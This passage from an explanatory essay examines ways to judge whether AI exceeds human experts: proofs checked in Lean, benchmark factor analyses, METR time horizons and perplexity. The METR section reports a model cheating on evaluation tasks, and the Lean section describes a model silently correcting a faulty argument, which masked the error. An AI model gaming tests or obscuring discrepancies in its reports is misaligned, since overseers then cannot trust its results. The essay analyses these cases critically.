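1. They solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, without seeing any answers.
2. They studied AlphaZero's preferred moves in those puzzles.
3. They solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

All four scored higher on the new puzzles than on the first set, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each person had only a few dozen puzzles and there was no control group, so some of the gain could have come from practice or chance. The researchers also counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, which was reasonable only because chess results had already shown that AlphaZero was the better player. In a field without such results, a rising score might mean only that the experts had learned to imitate the machine.

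### Problems nobody has solved

Unsolved problems in mathematics are another test without an expert answer key. An AI that solves even one has done something no person had managed.

Someone must still confirm that the problem was unsolved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved 10 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model had instead found published solutions that were missing from the website listing the problems.

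Mathematicians also have to check the proof. They increasingly use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in such detail that a small program, the kernel, can verify every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the proof has no gaps, even if its author is untrustworthy.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solutions would each merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found them. A model gets one attempt, a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It has no internet access, and the checker accepts only a proof of exactly the statement that Epoch supplied.

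The benchmark addresses the mathematician Terence Tao's complaints about announced AI successes. Companies publicise the problems their models solve but not the ones they fail on, so outsiders don't know the success rate. Often they also don't know the cost or how much people helped.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra disproved problem 74 for $218 and proved problem 126 for $247.

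Those scores understate what Astra could do. In less systematic attempts with larger budgets, it solved three more problems, each for more than $300. It solved problems 74 and 126 every time it tried, but problems 548 and 571 only once in three attempts each. All these attempts together cost over $220,000 in computing, while the official run cost roughly $20,000.

Requiring a Lean proof also makes the test harder than the mathematics alone. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, the written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the paper could cite. A model might therefore find a correct proof but score zero because it couldn't formalize the proof in Lean.

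By October 29, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release. In August, Bloom had estimated that AI had only ever solved three to five problems of this calibre.

### The Navier–Stokes claim and the 722 manuscripts

The most famous of the recent claims concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians have wondered for about 90 years whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, each with a $1 million prize.

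On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found such a "blowup". OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents, copies of the model that worked at the same time and exchanged messages. They reached the result about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version.

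The theorem in *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) is that, for any positive viscosity, some smooth outside force can make the top speed of a fluid initially at rest grow without limit as a fixed time approaches. The fluid's motion stays smooth until then, and its energy stays finite. Clay's statement of the Navier–Stokes problem allows such a force in two of its four versions. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that most people who talk about the problem mean the versions without a force, which the proof doesn't address.

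Clay said on September 11 that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Under its rules, a solution must have been in print for at least two years and be generally accepted by mathematicians before Clay will consider it. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize. As of late November, the result had a machine-checked proof, and Clay had provisionally acknowledged it but not yet fully accepted it.

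On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The manuscripts included solutions to many of Epoch's problems. Genewein and colleagues cite the release when they imagine a world in which anyone could produce hundreds of manuscripts for a few dollars.

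These results are strong evidence of superhuman mathematics in one sense, because no person had found the proofs, but weaker evidence that the model is cleverer than a mathematician. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours amount to 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. OpenAI's staff also chose the problems, moved agents onto the promising one and had software pass the best ideas from one group to another.

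The physicist Edward Witten made a similar point about OpenAI's later proof of part of another Millennium problem, on the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics. The proof builds on work by Tadeusz Balaban in the 1980s. In *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, Witten told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". As with Goertzel's remark about Astra, whether a model that does the work of ten Balabans is smarter than one Balaban depends on how much speed counts towards intelligence.

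### What a machine-checked proof settles

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement matches the problem people care about. A mathematician has to compare the two, which is usually much less work than reading the proof.

Even then, the written proof may be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked Astra to translate into Lean a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the factorisation equals −1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so anyone who treated it as a check on the original argument would have missed the error.

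Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes files. One estimate in the paper requires four additional derivatives of the input to control a certain number of derivatives of a solution, while the closest estimate in the Lean code requires five. Elsewhere the code proves a different bound by a different argument. They don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but they conclude that the paper needs the same peer review as any other. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

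That review takes a lot of work. The same article reports that mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London in October complained that AI companies had flooded the field with papers almost impossible for humans to understand. In the First Proof project, described by Adamczewski and Bloom, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 AI submissions, with two or three referees reading each one. At that rate, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need about 555 referees, and that estimate may be low because First Proof chose problems with short proofs.

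Some experts now accept results without fully understanding them. OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess the Yang–Mills proof. They checked that its roughly one million lines of Lean matched the problem and said on November 10 that they were satisfied, Mint reports. They also said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version.

The most extreme case is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released what he believes is a proof, found with the company's model Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its library, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems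 faster than they can* (2026) later reported that nobody outside the team had yet said they had confirmed the statement, but the certificate explicitly covers it.

Alpöge admits he doesn't fully understand the proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called its release "frankly completely outrageous" for that reason. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended the release and wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

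This separation mostly helps someone who wants to know whether an AI has surpassed mathematicians. A correct proof of a famous problem counts even if nobody can follow it, just as AlphaGo's win counted before anyone understood move 37. But its correctness doesn't show whether the model had a deep new idea or made an enormous search through known techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts may need time to tell these apart, because even a famous problem can be solved by a small change in existing methods.

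### Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

When neither a contest nor a proof is available, developers still have to train models on somebody's judgments, even if the model's own judgments are better. In December 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a small-scale version of this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small model in place of the human and a larger one in place of the superhuman AI.

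They first trained the weak model on correct answers and had it label new examples, with mistakes. Then they trained the strong model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained a strong model on the correct answers, which gave a ceiling. Their measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the strong model trained on weak labels scores 70%, the PGR is 10/20, or 50%. A PGR of zero would mean that the strong model scored only as well as the weak model.

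With a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Adding a training term that encouraged GPT-4 to favor its own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. Without that term, GPT-4 recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer. Burns and colleagues also warned that a strong model may imitate humans' mistakes more easily than a small model's mistakes.

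GPT-4 is long out of date, but the experiment is still relevant because it shows a model can outperform the people or programs that label its training data. Presumably, the strong model already had much of the ability from pretraining, and the labels mainly specified the task. Peter Hase and colleagues similarly found in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) that models trained on easy questions, which people can label reliably, often did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones.

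Calculating the PGR requires the correct answers. Burns and colleagues had them because the model they treated as superhuman outperformed GPT-2, not human experts. The developer of a model that surpassed human experts would lack those answers, and so would have no ceiling to compare the model with.

In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), Moses Charikar and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a strong model trained by a weaker one has a lower error than its teacher, by at least the amount by which the two disagree. If the teacher's average squared error is 0.30 and the disagreement, measured in the same way, is 0.10, the strong model's error is at most 0.20. A developer can measure the disagreement without an answer key, and so work out the minimum improvement if the assumptions hold. But one of them is that the strong model could learn the function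 that gives the true answers, which is difficult to check without an answer key.

### How soon an outcome reveals superiority

In every field, then, a developer has to ask what will eventually show who was right, and how long that will take.

| Field | What shows who was right | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Games | The result, over many games | Hours or days |
| Proofs | A Lean check, and a person's reading of the statement | Days to months |
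| Forecasting | The events themselves | Weeks to decades |
| Medicine | Patients' later health, ideally in a randomised trial | Months to years |
| Strategy | Often nothing conclusive | Unknown |

Forecasts can be scored objectively, but luck hides small differences in skill. Suppose an AI correctly gives each of a series of independent events an 80% chance, while experts say 70%. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The AI's expected score is 0.16 and the experts' is 0.17. The AI's expected lead would reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously, only after about 250 events. A developer could have the answer in a month if the questions are about the next month, but would have to wait until the 2040s if they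 are about that decade.

Testing an AI in medicine usually takes more cases and more time. If an AI's treatment plans raised five-year survival from 80% to 82%, a trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, plus five years of follow-up. By then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times. Diagnoses can be checked sooner, since a tumour that only the AI detected may become visible within a year.

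Strategic ability is the hardest to measure, because a government that takes an AI's advice in a crisis can't find out what would have happened if it had followed its own advisers. Small, repeated decisions are easier to test. A chain with 500 shops could let the AI set prices in a random half and managers set them in the rest, then compare profits after a few months. No government can run a war or a peace negotiation 500 times, so it would have to rely largely on human experts to judge the AI's advice, and the AI's judgment may already be better than theirs.

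## What benchmark scores show about general ability

Developers usually introduce a new model with a table of its scores on perhaps a dozen tests of mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge. Although the tests cover quite different skills, a model that does well on one tends to do well on the others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed the same pattern in people, whose scores on diverse cognitive tests were positively correlated. He proposed that a single ability, *g* or general intelligence, contributed to all of them. If models also had a *g*, a developer could perhaps measure it and see whether it exceeded that of humans.

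### How to extract a general factor

The raw material is a table with one row for each model and one column for each test. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, describes a common procedure:

1. Standardise each column. Subtract the test's average from every score and divide by the standard deviation, so that a score becomes, say, "1.5 standard deviations above the average model".
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship.
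3. Find the weights, one for each test, that make the weighted total vary as much as possible from model to model. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or bigger weights would always win.) This total is the first principal component, which serves as the general factor.
4. Divide its variance by the variance of all the tests together. The result is the share of variance that the factor explains.

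If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, the general factor explains (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the variance. With five tests, that is 84% if the correlations are 0.8. If the tests are unrelated, it falls to 20%, the share that a single test contributes.

Factor analysis, a close relative of principal component analysis, assumes that each test has some error specific to it, such as from a confusing instruction. Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that principal component analysis instead treats every quirk of a test as if it reflected ability. Percentages from the two methods are therefore only roughly comparable.

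A general factor is a statistical summary and may not correspond to any one thing inside the model. Krakauer separates the statistical *g*, which psychologists have repeatedly found, from the claim that one mental capacity causes it. Test scores could instead correlate because the tests draw on overlapping sets of small skills, as Godfrey Thomson argued against Spearman in 1916. Language models' scores also correlate because the models learn from much the same text and later models are better at nearly everything.

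### One factor or several

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models and found three factors rather than a single dominant one. They interpreted these as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Their statistical model fitted the data poorly, as they had expected with so few language models.

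*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a strong general factor in the scores of 591 models. Ilić and Gignac had also expected to find four narrower abilities, but found only one, a mixture of reading and specialised knowledge. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found one factor in the scores of 156 models, and Kearns and Krakauer each reported a dominant factor.

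| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor: 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor: 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Largest factor: 72% of the variance the tests share |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component: 90% |

In people, the general factor typically explains 40 to 50% of the variance, according to Ilić and Gignac. A higher figure for models doesn't mean that they have more general minds than we do. Benchmarks often contain hundreds of questions, so chance affects their scores less than scores on a short human test, and models don't get tired. Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests also didn't cover spatial ability, which a full human battery would include, and a narrower set of tests produces higher correlations.

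Scores on different benchmarks may also rise together partly because a table includes both old and new models, such as GPT-3.5 and its successors. Similarly, shoe size, vocabulary and arithmetic skill rise together among children aged four to sixteen because all three increase with age.

Size has a similar effect to age. The models Kearns used ranged from under one billion to over 140 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Size accounted for 47% of the variation in their scores on the largest factor, and removing its effect lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns therefore suspects that the largest factor is mostly a stand-in for size.

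The shape of the curve seems to matter at least as much. Scores can't go below zero or above 100%, so they tend to follow an S-shape as models improve, whereas ordinary factor analysis assumes a straight line. When Kearns allowed for the S-shape, the dominant factor split into three, which explained 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance. This happened even in a version of the analysis that ignored size. So the same scores can support one big ability or three smaller ones, depending on which shape the analysis assumes.

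Krakauer thinks the general factor has been weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance in scores among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It explained 80% among the next seven, and 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. He interprets this as a sign that models are specialising.

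Four models are too few to show this, as Krakauer acknowledges. With four models, the first component explains at least a third of the variance whatever the scores are, and with three, as in his earliest period, at least half. A general factor can also shrink because the tests have become too easy. By late 2024 the best models scored close to the maximum on several of these tests. Differences between scores that close to the maximum are largely noise, which lowers the correlations between tests.

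### Why the factor has no human level in it

Suppose that three models score 20, 40 and 60 on each of five tests. One factor explains all of the variance. This would be true whether a typical adult scored 10 or 95 on these tests, because the data include only the models' scores. If a new training method then raised every score by 30 points, the factor scores would stay the same, because the analysis first subtracts the average score on each test.

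Krakauer rescaled the general factor so that the weakest of his 19 models, Llama 2 70B Chat, scored 0 and the strongest, OpenAI's o1-preview from September 2024, scored 100. GPT-4 scored 58. If a stronger model were added to the sample, it would score 100 and GPT-4's score would fall, although GPT-4 would be no worse than before.

Ilić and Gignac argue that "artificial general intelligence" should refer to the pattern of correlations among test scores, not to a level of ability, because psychologists find *g* among people of every level of ability. On that usage, even a population of weak models could show AGI. They called their own result "artificial general ability" instead, because they thought true AGI should extend to spatial tests. Most people who ask whether AGI has arrived want to know the level of ability, which a factor analysis of models alone cannot measure.

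### Ability minus difficulty

Factor analysis also works best when every model has taken the same tests, which is awkward in a field where tests saturate and researchers replace them every year or two. Examiners who need to compare candidates from different years use item response theory instead. In its simplest useful form, the chance that a candidate answers a question correctly is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

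Here θ is the candidate's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Kearns uses a version that sets a minimum chance to account for guessing. On a question with four options, a candidate who can only guess has a 25% chance, and one whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5% chance.

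Because only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, a model that takes two tests makes it possible to compare models that took only one of them each. In a hypothetical example with a equal to 1, model A scores 50% on an old test and model B scores 50% on a new one. Model C takes both, scoring 88% on the old test and 27% on the new one. C's ability must be two units above the old test's difficulty and one unit below the new test's. The new test is therefore three units harder, and B's ability is three units higher than A's. B should score about 95% on the old test, which it never took.

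*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies the idea to whole benchmarks, giving each model a single capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses this kind of statistical model to put systems from different years on one scale. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores about 126 and OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) about 142. GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives that model a score of 167, the highest as of September 2026.

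A point on this scale has no natural meaning. Adding 1,000 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them and halving the slopes. Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so at that rate a point corresponds to about 26 days of progress at the frontier.

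How much a one-point gain in ability raises a model's test score depends on the test. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ability of 150 scores 50% and a model at 151 scores 55%. Between 167 and 168, the score rises only from 96.8% to 97.3%.

A single score per model also hides differences in what models are good at. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that one model may be better at coding while another is better with images. It cites an analysis of nearly the same data in which a second component separated out models that were strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. The analyst named this component "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

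Using Epoch's index to score a group of adults on the same benchmarks would mean assuming that whatever is harder for a model is also harder for a person, which is often false. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models on Raven's matrices, puzzles that ask for the missing piece of a three-by-three pattern. People had averaged 81% on the picture version in earlier research, while a pilot group of nine scored only about 44% on a version made of letters and symbols. The models generally did better with symbols than with pictures. No single pair of difficulty values for the two versions can describe both groups, so an overall score for humans would depend on how many picture puzzles the index included.

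### Human working time as a measure of difficulty

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, connects its scale to people more directly. Its measure, the time horizon, comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), and works as follows:

1. METR assembles tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that range from a few seconds' work to many hours'.
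2. Skilled people do the tasks, and METR records how long the successful ones take. For some of the longest tasks it relies on estimates.
3. A model attempts each task several times.
4. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures: P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))), where t is the human working time for the task, and h and β are numbers chosen to fit the results.
5. The value of h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the curve predicts that it will succeed half the time.

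This is the item-response formula again, with the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty. For example, a model with a horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6 should succeed on 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of sixteen-hour tasks. It should reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 48 minutes or less. These times are how long the tasks take a person, and the model might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

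METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave GPT-4 a time horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 one of 214 minutes, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours. METR gave only a lower bound of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

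The problem is that there are too few long tasks. The January collection had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person more than eight hours. Someone has to invent such tasks, check them and ideally pay experts to spend days on each. If a model succeeds on 70% of 31 tasks, the standard error is about eight percentage points. With a β of 0.6, and treating the tasks as equally long, an error of that size changes the estimated horizon by a factor of about 1.5. Once a model succeeds at nearly everything, the curve doesn't fall to 50% within the range of the tasks, so the horizon is a guess extrapolated beyond the longest ones.

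Cheating makes the estimate even less reliable. In June 2026 METR published three values for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated, and said that the figures were not robust. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at sixteen-hour tasks, succeeding honestly in four, cheating in three and failing in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success.

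| Treatment of the three cheating attempts | Success rate | Estimated horizon (β = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40% | 10 hours |
| Leave them out | 57% | 22 hours |
| Count them as successes | 70% | 43 hours |

All three treatments are defensible. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it may be able to do it without cheating, and finding the loophole may have taken some skill.

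Even with an unlimited supply of long tasks, no particular time horizon would show that a model had reached human level. A model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half the time on tasks that skilled people complete in 16 hours. But a good programmer may also fail at a two-hour cybersecurity task outside her field. Time horizons are better for measuring how fast models are improving than for identifying when they surpassed people.

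### Ten abilities from human psychology

Tests of general ability can also be based on what psychologists know about human intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of human abilities that psychologists built from decades of factor analysis. A system can earn up to 10 points for each of ten abilities, and 100 points would make it an AGI.

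| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The scores are at least a year out of date, since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The table is still useful because, unlike a general factor, it shows where a model falls short. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for storing long-term memories, because it learned nothing lasting from its conversations.

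Hendrycks and colleagues give the abilities equal weight to reward breadth, but the overall score then depends on how they divide those abilities. Memory appears three times in the list, so it counts for 30 points. If it appeared once, as the average of its three parts, GPT-5 would score 65% instead of 57%. An employer might also object that speed makes up a tenth of the score while keeping promises to customers, for example, isn't counted.

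As with the average in the earlier ten-task example, strength in one ability can make up for the absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that a system with 90 points but no long-term memory would suffer from a kind of amnesia. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a weighted geometric mean for a different list of ten qualities, including planning, tool use and economic output. A geometric mean multiplies the scores before taking a root, so uneven scores lower the total. Applied to the table above, it would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero, because each has a score of zero in at least one ability.

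An overall score of zero is a poor summary of GPT-5, which had improved on seven of the ten abilities. But anyone who thinks a mind that can't remember yesterday isn't generally intelligent would reach a similar verdict. Taking the list of abilities from psychology doesn't settle how to combine the scores.

### When the test itself is wrong

All of these methods take the benchmark scores as given. Psychologists first ask about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Kearns explains two signs of it. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate with one another, and they should correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on tests of something else. If a model's score on one mathematics benchmark predicts its score on another no better than it predicts its knowledge of geography, nobody has shown that models have a separate mathematical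 ability. The strong general factor therefore gives some reason to doubt that benchmarks named after specific abilities measure those abilities in particular.

In *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half of the benchmarks aimed to measure something abstract, such as reasoning, without defining it clearly. Only 16% included statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty for comparing models. A model that can correctly answer 80% of a large pool of equivalent questions will usually score between about 74% and 86% on a random set of 200, so a lead of two or three points may be due to chance.

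Benchmarks also contain errors. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software, and a model gets credit for a problem if its code changes pass hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that wrote only correct code could score as low as 84%.

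OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Leaked problems raise scores, while faulty tests lower them. A model that has memorized the published fix may pass a faulty test that a better programmer would fail, so the weaker model can score higher. OpenAI has an interest in which benchmarks people use to judge its products, but Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models, also rated SWE-bench Verified as flawed in September.

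Professional mathematicians wrote the problems in Epoch's own FrontierMath, and they made mistakes too. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a revision in June 2026 corrected errors in 42% of the problems. If every error had made the expected answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58%, though some errors were presumably less serious. At first, hardly anyone could have noticed the errors from the scores, because the best model got about 5% on Tier 4, the hardest set, when the set came out in July 2025. A ceiling of 58% makes no visible difference to a score that low.

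By September 2026 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the set saturated, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The test was meant to stay out of reach but was saturated after about fourteen months. It can no longer distinguish Astra from a much more capable model.

### Abilities missing from the tests

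A high score on a sound benchmark whose answers haven't leaked is good evidence that the model can do that kind of task with that harness. Because benchmark scores are correlated, it is also decent evidence that the model will rank near the top on similar benchmarks. If the benchmark has a proper human baseline, a developer can say that the model beat the people in that baseline at those tasks. Concluding that the model is "smarter than humans" would also require the tests to be a fair sample of everything intelligence is used for, and no statistical method can check this from the scores alone.

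Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, doubt that benchmarks are a fair sample of the tasks that require general ability. Benchmarks mostly set well-specified problems with clear answers, while people often show their intelligence when goals conflict, information is missing and nobody has said what the task is. Fletcher and Khan regard good benchmark performance as necessary but not sufficient for a claim of AGI. The objection is sound, but it can be used to reject any benchmark result, since any task a benchmark specifies is by definition well specified. It would be stronger if critics named the messy tasks in advance and said what would count as doing them well.

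Haznitrama and colleagues looked for abilities that standard benchmarks miss by giving ten models tests that doctors and psychologists use on people. The models' scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on standard benchmarks, so a developer who had only those benchmarks would have learned almost nothing about this ability. But with ten models or fewer, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The average of all the researchers' tests correlated strongly (0.86) with the standard benchmarks, so the benchmarks already captured most of what the tests measured.

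Another of their tests shows more clearly how test designers can overlook an ability. Candidates open boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens, and have to avoid boxes they have already emptied. People found it hard to remember which boxes they had opened, but scored almost perfectly when they could see a record of their moves. Several models scored close to zero on the harder picture version even though they were given the full record. Few designers of a test for people would think to check whether a candidate can use such a record.

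Test batteries that come from human psychology tend to miss abilities that nearly everyone has. Factor analysis finds only abilities on which test-takers differ, because it explains variation in scores, and there is none when everyone scores the same. Something that nearly every healthy adult can do, such as noticing that an exam has ended, will therefore not show up as a dimension of human intelligence, even if we rely on it heavily. A model could match people on every ability in the battery and still lack one of these.

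The same gap in testing also hides strengths. Psychologists have no reason to test for an ability that no person has, so no intelligence test includes reading ten thousand laboratory reports in an hour and identifying the two that contradict each other. A table of AI models' benchmark scores won't show such an ability either unless someone adds a benchmark that measures it.

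## Text-prediction error as a measure of intelligence

A measure that didn't require anyone to think of the right abilities in advance would avoid this problem. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22, 2026. He wants developers to publish their models' log-perplexity, the average error in predicting the next piece of text, and treat it as a shared indicator of intelligence.

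OpenAI had privately tracked text-prediction error for years. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI staff who joke that a model is its "monorepo loss", its prediction error on the repository that holds the company's code. One says that "lower test loss means greater intelligence in all these intangible, amazing, mysterious ways".

Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's abilities, while prompting, reinforcement learning and other later methods mostly bring them out. Benchmarks also go out of date. Giving GPT-2 most of today's tests would make little sense, and GPT-4 had largely saturated the tests of GPT-2's time. Prediction error is a single number that developers can calculate for both old and new models.

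### How to calculate log-perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The tester looks up the probability it gave to the token that really did come next, and averages the results over N tokens:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

L is the log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss, and the perplexity is e^L. Suppose a text begins "She opened the" and continues "door and left".

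| Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | Error (natural logarithm) | Error in bits (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| door | 1/2 | 0.693 | 1 |
| and | 1/4 | 1.386 | 2 |
| left | 1/8 | 2.079 | 3 |
| **Average** | | **1.386** | **2** |

The perplexity is e^1.386, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0. Overconfidence raises perplexity sharply. If the model had given "left" a probability of only 1/1,000, its perplexity on these three tokens would have been 20.

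### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

Pachocki calls a pretrained model a compressor, because anyone who can predict text well can also store it in less space. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same model. The sender draws a line from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them. "Door" has a probability of 1/2, so it gets half the line. She divides that half in the same way, and "and" gets a quarter of it. She then divides that piece, and "left" gets an eighth of it. The three words together correspond to a segment that takes up 1/64 of the line.

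Each binary digit halves the line, so it takes about six digits to pick out a point inside that stretch, which matches the sum of the errors in bits in the table. The receiver divides the line the same way using his copy of the model, finds the stretch that contains the point, and recovers the words. This method, called arithmetic coding, makes an entire message at most about two bits longer than the sum of its errors.

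A good compressor can also be used to predict text. It gives likely texts short codes and unlikely texts long ones, so you could predict the next word by checking which continuation adds the fewest bits. A program that compresses a text to k bits in effect gives it a probability of 2^(−k).

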